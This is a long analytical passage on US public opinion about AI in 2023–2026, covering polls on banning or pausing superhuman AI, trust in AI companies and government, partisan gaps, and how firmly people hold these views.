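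In the other format, each person had to pick a single position. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable, and 16% would let companies develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. People were less strict about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals in many fields. Only 17% wanted to rule it out forever, and 40% wanted proof of safety first.

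The 30% is far below what pollsters get when they ask only for or against:

- In 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.
- In September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters told Bryson Gillette that they opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) covers this survey in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
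- The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence.

The missing "not until it's safe" option probably explains most of the gap. Without it, people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe have to choose between a ban and no ban, and a ban is closer to what they want today. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, the "never" and "not until it's safe" responses add up to 64%, about the same as support for a ban when the question is simpler. So roughly half of the apparent support for a ban seems to depend on whether developers can show that the technology is safe.

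The Sanders/Casar figure is the hardest of these to interpret because it covers two measures at once. A voter who wanted the pause but not the ban had to accept or reject both. If respondents knew it was Sanders's bill, their opinion of him probably influenced some of their answers.

Anthis and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents would ban sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Respondents were not all judging the same ban, because one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. For them, the ban would cover products on the market, while for most of the others it would cover something that did not exist yet.

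Opposition to superhuman AI was 63% in 2023, 64% in 2025 (counting those who want proof of safety first) and 58% in 2026. The question wordings differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign in these figures that opposition grew much as AI became far more capable.

### Slow down or stop?

Most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). This was true even though most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

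Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, had read his own group's polling the same way two years earlier. In Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, he said that the public did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted guardrails instead. His group campaigns for regulation, so he had little reason to play down support for anything stronger. The market research firm Ipsos found a similar mixture in March 2026. According to Public Citizen, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advancement. At least 42% must have agreed with both, and they evidently expect AI to keep advancing.

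The CBS poll is consistent with the 67% support for a pause if people hear "pause" as a strong way of saying "slow down", even though it literally means a stop. Some evidence suggests that people don't pay close attention to the terms. Verasight's pause, which 67% supported, would end once stronger regulations were in place, and Congress could in principle manage that within a year. Support was almost as high, at 64%, for the Future of Life Institute's version, which would end only when safety was proven. That might never happen for superhuman AI, so the pause could become a permanent ban.

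### Who paid for the poll

Campaign groups would like to publish high figures, so it's worth checking whether their polls find more support than others do. Similar questions exist for three proposals:

| Proposal | Independent or commercial poll | Campaign group's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Put safety or care ahead of speed | 80% (Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall) | 75% in each party (AI Policy Institute, 2024, in Public Citizen) |
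| Slow development down | 66% (Ipsos, 2026, in Public Citizen) | 72% (AI Policy Institute, 2023, in Public Citizen) |
| Pause advanced AI | 67% (Verasight, 2025) | 64% (Bryson Gillette, 2025) |

The campaign group's figure is higher in only one row, and the two polls in that row are more than two years apart. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, does have a point of view, but its main concern is keeping America ahead in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want a large majority for slower development. On this evidence, the sponsor doesn't make much difference to the percentage. One reason may be that campaign groups often hire the same firms as other clients. YouGov, for example, did the fieldwork for the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll. Another may be that independent pollsters also write questions that encourage support, as Verasight did.

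But campaigners can choose which results to publish and how to describe them. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, opens its collection of polls by stating that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The polls instead show large majorities for rules, testing and a slower pace, and in one of them only 17% wanted expert-level AI never to exist. The group's numbers can be trusted, but a reader who relied on its opening sentence would expect the public to demand a general ban after a disaster.

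### What supporters have agreed to

These majorities want slower, more careful development but have not settled on a specific policy. After an AI disaster, a senator who proposed mandatory safety tests and another who proposed a complete halt could each cite an existing majority, and many of the same people would be in both.

Supporters have also not agreed to large sacrifices. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development and Axios's accepted later breakthroughs, but neither firm described a loss that a person would notice, such as a higher bill or a treatment that arrives too late. Verasight mentioned no downside. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 47% held both views. The firm did not ask how long a delay in cures these respondents would accept, which would be a much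 better measure of their commitment than the 64%.

People can also support a pause in a survey without worrying much about AI. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 51% supported a six-month pause, but only 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI in their daily lives. So at least 23% of adults supported the pause while worrying only a little or not at all. A good argument against a pause might persuade many of these people, since they have so little invested in the idea.

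Many people also worry about AI without supporting a ban. In September 2026, nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence, according to a CNN poll covered in The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026). In a Bryson Gillette poll the same month, the share of voters who opposed companies building such a system was about 30 points lower.

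Some of these people may think that nobody can prevent superhuman AI. In the 2025 survey, 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected technical limits or the government to prevent it. Since 64% wanted it either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe, at least 31% of adults objected to superhuman AI under current conditions but expected it anyway. If a disaster led Congress to seriously consider a ban, these people might start to demand what they already wanted but had thought impossible.

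## Trust in AI companies and in government regulation of AI

About a quarter of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In the yearly Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, and Gallup reports that it fell to 27% in 2026. Among people under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. If under-30s make up a fifth of adults, they account for about half of the national fall. Over the same year, they also became much more likely to say AI does more harm than good, so it's hard to tell whether they lost trust in businesses or in AI itself.

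Confidence in large technology companies has been declining for longer. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults, 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them, compared with 24% a year earlier and 32% in 2020. The poll's margin of error is 4 points, so the drop since 2025 could be sampling error, but the drop since 2020 is too large for that. Not all of the other respondents were hostile, since 38% had "some" confidence and 41% had very little or none.

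Between 2023 and 2025, trust in businesses to use AI rose by 10 points, while confidence in large technology companies fell from 26% to 24%. "Businesses" include banks that use AI to catch fraud and shops that use it to answer customers. People may have got used to these uses of AI without gaining confidence in the companies that build the systems.

### Products, companies and their leaders

People can trust a chatbot more than the company that makes it, and the company more than the person who runs it. Morning Consult, a commercial polling firm, regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. In spring 2026, ChatGPT had a net trust score of +18, meaning that the share who trusted it was 18 points larger than the share who distrusted it (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a net score of +9, with 32% expressing trust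 and 23% distrust.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did far worse in a poll that the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab published in August 2026. They asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 31% trusted Altman, second to the 35% who trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Elon Musk got 30%, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg 29%, Google's Sundar Pichai 26% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 24%. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, came last with 21% and 19%.

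In November 2026, Pew asked adults how much confidence they had in technology leaders as a group to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% had confidence. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) breaks the answers down into 4% with a great deal of confidence, 29% with a fair amount, 45% with little and 22% with none.

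| Rated | Respondents | Question | Net trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All adults | Trust it to do the right thing | +18 | Laughlin |
| OpenAI | All adults | Trust it to do the right thing | +9 | Laughlin |
| AI companies in general | All adults | Trust them to use AI responsibly | −14 | Laughlin |
| Technology company leaders | All adults | Confidence that they act in the public's best interests | −34 | Ludwig |
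| Sam Altman | Ages 18–34 | Trust him to act responsibly on AI | −38 | TechSpot |

Some of this spread comes from people who have no opinion. Morning Consult lets respondents say so, and 44% did for OpenAI and 73% for Anthropic. In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll, the "don't trust" shares in Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) and the "trust" shares in TechSpot's article add up to 100% for each executive, so the poll apparently offered only those two answers. If so, the 76% who didn't trust Amodei probably included many who had never heard of him. Wilkins's title claims much more than the poll shows, because people can answer "don't trust" without hating the executive.

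Poll results on trust in AI companies also depend on how the question is worded. Morning Consult's average net score for ten leading AI brands was +8.5 in April 2026. In the firm's separate 6 May poll of 1,048 adults about who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14. People may think of the chatbot that helped with a cover letter when asked about a brand, but may think of layoffs and deepfakes when asked about AI companies.

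Questions about leaders also vary in scope. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked in November, covers the general trustworthiness of the leaders of all major AI companies. Someone who considers an executive honest but reckless with AI could give a good rating in YouGov's poll and a bad one in the CNBC poll.

Morning Consult also gave people a list of statements about AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them, so at least 60% agreed with neither. Just 13% agreed that AI companies respond quickly when their products cause harm. Few people would initially be inclined to believe a company that said after an accident that it had the problem under control.

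In Britain, too, AI companies are less popular than ChatGPT, their best-known product. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons have a negative view of the companies, yet ChatGPT's net trust score in Britain was +11. Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Laughlin found a similar order in the United States, where AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 brand categories, behind tobacco and sports betting. ChatGPT's net trust scores were much higher in Nigeria (+80) and India (+73), and the United States ranked 21st of 28 countries.

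An accident could change opinion of a single company much more than confidence in large technology companies as a group, which can't fall by more than 20 points from where it is now. If the accident involved Anthropic, most Americans would form their first opinion of the company from news of the accident.

### Whether people trust the government to act

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a probability-panel survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July 2026. In it, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The "too little" share was 65% in February and March, a difference that could be sampling error. Among heavy AI users, 63% said "too little", compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

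People can want the government to do more about AI without trusting it to do the job well. In Gallup's June survey, 27% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the presidency, and 27% had that much in the Supreme Court. Only 9% had that much confidence in Congress, which would have to pass any major AI law, and 54% had very little or none. If the Annenberg and Gallup surveys are accurate, at least 22% of adults both think the government has done too little about AI and have very little or no confidence in Congress.

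Other comparisons don't favour the government either. In Pew's November survey, elected officials got 32% and technology leaders got 33%, a difference within sampling error. Morning Consult found lower net trust in the federal government (−28) than in AI companies (−14), but it asked about *using* AI responsibly, and a government department that uses AI badly could still be a competent regulator.

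People are also divided on who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey's spring round, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. Among the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. An expert body may appeal to people who want strict rules but don't want politicians to write them. The Annenberg question didn't include that option, and some of the 33% who were unsure might have chosen it.

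To learn whether the people who distrust AI companies also distrust the government, researchers have to ask the same respondents about both, because national totals don't show the overlap.

### What predicts support for slowing or banning AI

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. The respondents came from commercial survey panels, and the sample matched census figures for age, sex, race, education, income and region. The survey measured six things, mostly on scales from 1 to 7:

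- **Trust in government** combines how far people trust governments as part of the AI system with two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
- **Trust in AI companies** combines general trust in them with whether their developers put safety over profits and can control every version of an AI.
- **Trust in AI technologies** is the average trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
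- **Perceived risk** is the average agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations.
- **Support for slowing AI** covers public campaigns and government regulation to slow development.
- **Support for bans** covers AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

People who distrusted AI companies tended to distrust governments too. Trust in companies had a correlation of 0.68 with the single direct question on trust in governments, which is strong for survey answers. Average trust was 3.09 for governments and 3.42 for companies, both below the scale's midpoint of 4. But average agreement that governments could effectively enforce AI regulations was 4.79. Many people apparently believed that the government had the power to regulate AI and still didn't trust it. That would explain how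 most Americans can want more regulation from institutions they trust so little.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well each attitude predicted support for slowing and banning AI, holding the other attitudes constant. They did this first with only the three kinds of trust, then with perceived risk added. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A result of +0.49 means that people one standard deviation higher on that attitude were typically 0.49 standard deviations higher in support.

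| | Slowing, trust only | Slowing, with risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of both. Age, sex, income, political orientation and similar background facts explained only 6 to 8% of the variation on their own. Trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans once perceived risk was included. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust may affect support mainly through perceived risk, since people who trust the companies also tend to think AI is less dangerous.

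The positive figures for government trust apply only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI technologies. Overall, people who trust the government more are no more supportive of slowing AI down, because they also tend to trust companies and AI technologies more, both of which go with less support. A person one standard deviation above average on government trust was typically also 0.50 standard deviations above average on trust in companies and 0.39 above on trust in AI technologies. Using the trust-only figures for slowing AI, the total is 0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39), or about −0.05, which is practically zero.

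Belief in the government's power may also matter more than trust in it. When Bullock and colleagues dropped the two questions about power and kept only the direct question about trust, the figures for government fell from 0.23 and 0.20 to 0.09 for both policies. This fits the idea that people support regulation they think would work, even if they have a low opinion of the regulators.

### From one survey to a shock

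These results may not reliably predict how people would react to a disaster. If they did, and a disaster raised everyone's perceived risk by one standard deviation (1.62 points on the 7-point scale), multiplying by 0.49 would put average support for slowing AI at about 5.55, up from 4.79.

But the 0.49 comes from comparing different people at one time and doesn't show what happens when the same person becomes more afraid. People may call AI dangerous because they already want it stopped, much as many of Ross Perot's supporters seem to have adopted his complaints after choosing him. A general dislike of new technology could also lead people to give both answers. In either case, a disaster could raise perceived risk while support for a slowdown rises much less than predicted, if at all.

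Part of the link may come from how the survey was worded. All four risk statements and most of the policy statements counted agreement as concern or support, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. The averages show a small sign of this. Support for regulation that slows AI averaged 4.90 and opposition to it averaged 3.40, but perfectly consistent answers would have put opposition at 3.10. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this kind of problem and found no serious sign of it, but they acknowledge the check is not definitive. They also say their data can't establish causes and call for experiments and repeated surveys.

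The forecast could be too low as well as too high, because a disaster might increase support for a slowdown among both worried and unworried people. A single survey shows the difference in support between the two groups but can't show this shift, which would mean a larger constant in the before-and-after equation.

A disaster would probably also change trust, not just perceived risk. If the public blamed both the company and regulators, trust in each might fall by one standard deviation. Based on the study's figures, the loss of trust in the company would raise support for slowing AI by 0.14, and the loss of trust in the government would lower it by 0.16, so the two effects would almost cancel out. Trust in companies had no clear effect of its own on support for bans, so the drop in support from lower trust in the government would not be offset.

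## Differences between Republicans and Democrats

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the parties became equally worried in 2025, and Democrats are now more worried on most measures. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, trace the change using answers to Pew's question on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. The table combines their figures with those in Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

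| More concerned than excited (%) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | about 46 | 31 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 59 | 46 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 51 |

From 2021 to 2023, concern rose by about the same amount in both parties, so the gap hardly changed. The gap closed over the next two years, as Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5.

Pew Research Center broke down its June 2026 result by age but not by party, so the 2026 party figures come from other questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on society. The difference looked much larger in late September, when 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in an AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too quickly (reported by Labow).

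YouGov asked about the pace of AI four months before AP-NORC did, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents answered "too quickly", a party gap of only 5 points. Events over the summer could have widened the gap. In September, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump rejected the idea. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious that month. But the gap on pace may not have grown as much as the YouGov and AP-NORC polls suggest, because the two firms asked different questions and sample people differently, and neither asked the same question about pace before and after the summer.

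The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its questions in 2026, mostly with the same people. The table shows the percentages by party.

| | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Gap, Feb–Mar | Gap, Jun–Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 80 | 53 | 58 | 24 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57 | 69 | 39 | 54 | 18 | 15 |
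| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45 | 41 | 38 | 36 | 7 | 5 |

The party gap didn't widen on any of the three questions from winter to midsummer. The changes in the gaps are well within sampling error, and so are the rises in the share of each party who wanted more regulation. Only the growth in opposition to data centres is clearly too large to be chance. If the parties did move apart in 2026, they probably did so after July.

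### How much party matters

We can compare these gaps by calculating the correlation between each answer and party, from 0 (party doesn't help predict the answer) to 1 (all Democrats answer one way and all Republicans the other). If the parties are the same size, the correlation is the gap between them divided by 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the average of the two parties' shares. The last two rows use the September poll of likely voters in *Trump and AI*, and the figures on confidence come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

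| Answer, 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | 41 | 36 | 0.05 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | 65 | 53 | 0.12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 74 | 61 | 0.14 |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76 | 54 | 0.23 |
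| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | 80 | 58 | 0.24 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53 | 29 | 0.24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86 | 18 | 0.68 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of his job | 95 | 23 | 0.73 |

On this evidence, Republicans and Democrats broadly agree about AI itself and differ in degree. They are almost equally likely to expect AI to harm the country, and they differ only a little on whether it should be slowed or regulated. They differ greatly on the president's AI policy, but those answers mostly reflect their views of the president. AI could still become a partisan issue, and the two September results on pace and risk are the best evidence that it has started to.

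Annenberg's more detailed questions show the same pattern. Its two surveys together asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, and Democrats were more negative than Republicans about every one. But both parties leaned the same way on 12 of the 13. Both expected harm to jobs, privacy and children's safety online, and 57% of each expected AI to benefit medical research. The exception was the effectiveness of government services, where Republicans leaned slightly positive (31% positive, 26% negative) and Democrats leaned clearly negative (18% positive, 37% negative).

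### Shared aims and disputed ones

Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities for the government. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In Annenberg's poll, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, and most Republicans who didn't answer "too little" said it had done about the right amount.

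Politicians have sometimes agreed too. Tech Brew reports that in the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a measure that would have restricted the states' ability to regulate AI. Republicans were divided over regulation, and the party's populists were increasingly at odds with the industry's supporters.

The parties differ more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of voters, about six in ten Democrats said the country should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans said it should act independently. A domestic safety law would therefore start with support in both parties, while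 an international treaty to slow AI could divide them even if it imposed the same rules.

### Trust in the parties and the president

Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the September AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

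Other polls that month disagreed about which party was ahead:

- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. AI was the only bright spot for the party in that poll.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then found that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI.

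Many people may have no real preference between the parties on AI, which would help explain these results. When a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, the 39% who distrust both parties have to decline to answer or pick one, perhaps the party they prefer on other issues. Voters in Quinnipiac's poll favoured Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 51% to 39%, so general support for the party could explain much of its lead on AI. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, which suggests that voters are more certain about wanting stricter rules than about which party would introduce them.

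Republicans are also much less sure about Trump's AI policy than about Trump. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of them approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were undecided and 18% disapproved. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI and only 10% were unsure. So far more Republicans than Democrats might still make up their minds about his AI policy.

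### Use of AI, age and data centres

Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally, so differences in use can't explain why Democrats are now more negative about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots. In Annenberg's summer survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Use is still related to individuals' opinions, since 54% of people who hadn't used AI that month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

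At the start of Trump's second term, Republicans were already more excited about AI than Democrats, although the two groups used it at similar rates. The Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), a think tank's survey of voters in February 2025, found that 14% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats described themselves as excited about AI, while 21% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats used some form of it every day.

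Fear for their own jobs may account for some of the Democrats' pessimism. In Annenberg's winter survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among those who were working, the figures were about 48% and 31%. Democrats may be more likely to do work that AI can take over, but people who already dislike AI may also be quicker to see it as a threat to their jobs.

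Age probably has only a small effect, though Axios suggests it is also part of the explanation because young voters lean left and have become more anxious about AI. Pew's trends from 2023 to 2025 were up 5 points for under-30s and down about 6 for over-50s. If the share of under-30s is 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of over-50s is 10 points lower, these trends would move the gap between the parties by only about 1 point (0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 6), compared with the actual change of 14 points.

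Data centres are a more plausible cause, since they have become a prominent issue in elections. Democrats dislike them more than Republicans do, and Annenberg found the widest party gap on the environment, which 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans as a whole became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year.

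Opposition to data centres grew in both parties in 2026, by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so it can't have made the parties' views diverge. It doesn't seem to have changed opinion of AI in general either. While opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% of all adults, the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%.

### The president's example

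Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". This is an elite cue, meaning a signal from a prominent person about which position fits their side. It could make Republicans more favorable toward AI and Democrats less favorable. Pew's results on American leadership in AI are consistent with this, although the age gap on that question was larger than the party gap. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said that leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

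The best evidence for the president's influence comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, which measures the reputations of America's most visible companies. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. But Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

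The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that some people judge these companies by how they get on with the president. If Republicans had become more positive about the whole AI industry while their party was in power, Anthropic should have benefited too. This is only one comparison, though, and Anthropic is much less familiar to the public. Many people may not know about its dispute with the administration.

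Even so, Republicans don't all share Trump's views on AI. More than half of them told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, although he opposes slowing it down. Democrats haven't all turned against AI in response to him either. In the Axios Harris poll, 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. If the new party gap is a response to Trump, he has changed the views of a minority of each party.

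### Who holds the White House

The change of president in January 2025 best explains the shift in trust in the government. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The gap between the parties reversed, swinging by 29 points, while the national figure rose by only 5 points, from 62% to 67%.

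The reversal may have come quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. This survey asked about trust rather than confidence, so its figures can't be compared directly with those for 2024 and 2026, but the large Republican lead is hard to explain without a reversal.

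A change of president explains the other shifts less well. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence in American *companies* to develop AI responsibly also fell, from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. These changes were smaller, and since the president doesn't run the companies, they would make more sense if people had come to associate the companies with Trump. The gap in concern about AI narrowed at some point between August 2023 and June 2025. Biden was president for most of that time, so the gap may have narrowed before Trump took office.

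Predicting which party would trust the regulators after an AI disaster therefore requires a survey taken under the president in office at the time. The 2024 figures would have led to the wrong prediction in February 2026, even though they were less than two years old.

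## How firmly people hold their views on AI

Two people can give a pollster the same answer about AI but differ greatly in how likely they are to repeat it. A radiographer who has spent a year watching software read scans, and has decided that AI will do more harm than good, will probably say the same in four months. Her neighbour, who gave the same answer but had never thought about the question before the survey, might answer differently next time. Both count equally in the poll's headline result, but only the radiographer's answer is much use for predicting what she will say after an AI disaster.

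### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents are like the neighbour. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on political issues in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer.

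Random answers may not be visible in a poll's overall percentages. Suppose the same 100 people are polled twice. Sixty have fixed views, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 40 answer at random each time. Both polls will show about 50% saying yes, although around 20 people will have changed their answer. The test–retest correlation will be 0.60, the same as the share of people with fixed views.

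Zaller, another political scientist, argued instead that people's answers are unstable because they hold conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A woman who likes her chatbot but fears for her son's job could speak well or badly of AI, depending on what she read that morning. News of an AI disaster would bring her fears to mind, at least while the coverage lasted. Zaller later wrote that he had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words for a pollster. Someone who gives vague or changeable answers about AI could therefore still react strongly to an accident.

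Many people say they have no opinion when a survey offers that option. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's winter 2026 survey, only 9% were unsure about AI's overall impact on the country, but 26% were unsure about its impact on household utility costs and 30% about its impact on competition with China. The general question may be easier to answer without knowing much. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, 29% of likely voters had no view on the president's handling of AI policy, compared with only 2% on his job performance.

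### What makes an attitude strong

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists persuasion and affects what people think and do. Miller and Peterson (2004) list importance, certainty, knowledge, extremity and ambivalence among the attributes that researchers have linked to strength. Having a personal stake in an issue can also affect strength. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for separate qualities with different causes. For example, a programmer might consider AI extremely important to her future but have no idea whether it will make her richer or put her out of work.

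In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of Americans said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, though only 23% said they had heard a great deal. These answers were not very stable, as they had a correlation of only 0.56 with the answers the same people gave four months earlier.

Pollsters seldom ask how certain people are of their views on AI. The share choosing the most extreme answers is a rough substitute. In the summer survey, 21% expected AI's impact to be very negative and 8% very positive, while 35% expected equal good and harm. But certainty alone may not predict how stable those views are. Earlier evidence that certainty makes attitudes stable is mixed, according to Luttrell, Petty and Briñol in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*. The three experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*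 (2008) suggest why: greater certainty strengthened one-sided attitudes but not ambivalent ones. An American who is quite sure that AI is both useful and dangerous could therefore still be easy to persuade.

A growing minority of workers have a personal stake in AI. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers in a Gallup poll worried that technology could make their job obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. In the winter Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people worried about losing either a job or some hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

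Party loyalty can also keep people from changing their opinions, but it does so less for AI than for older issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. Many people apparently don't yet associate either party with a position on AI, so they have no party line to follow.

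### How much AI matters to voters

AI had low salience in mid-2026, meaning that it mattered little to people compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two, compared with between 5 and 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to how high people ranked AI.

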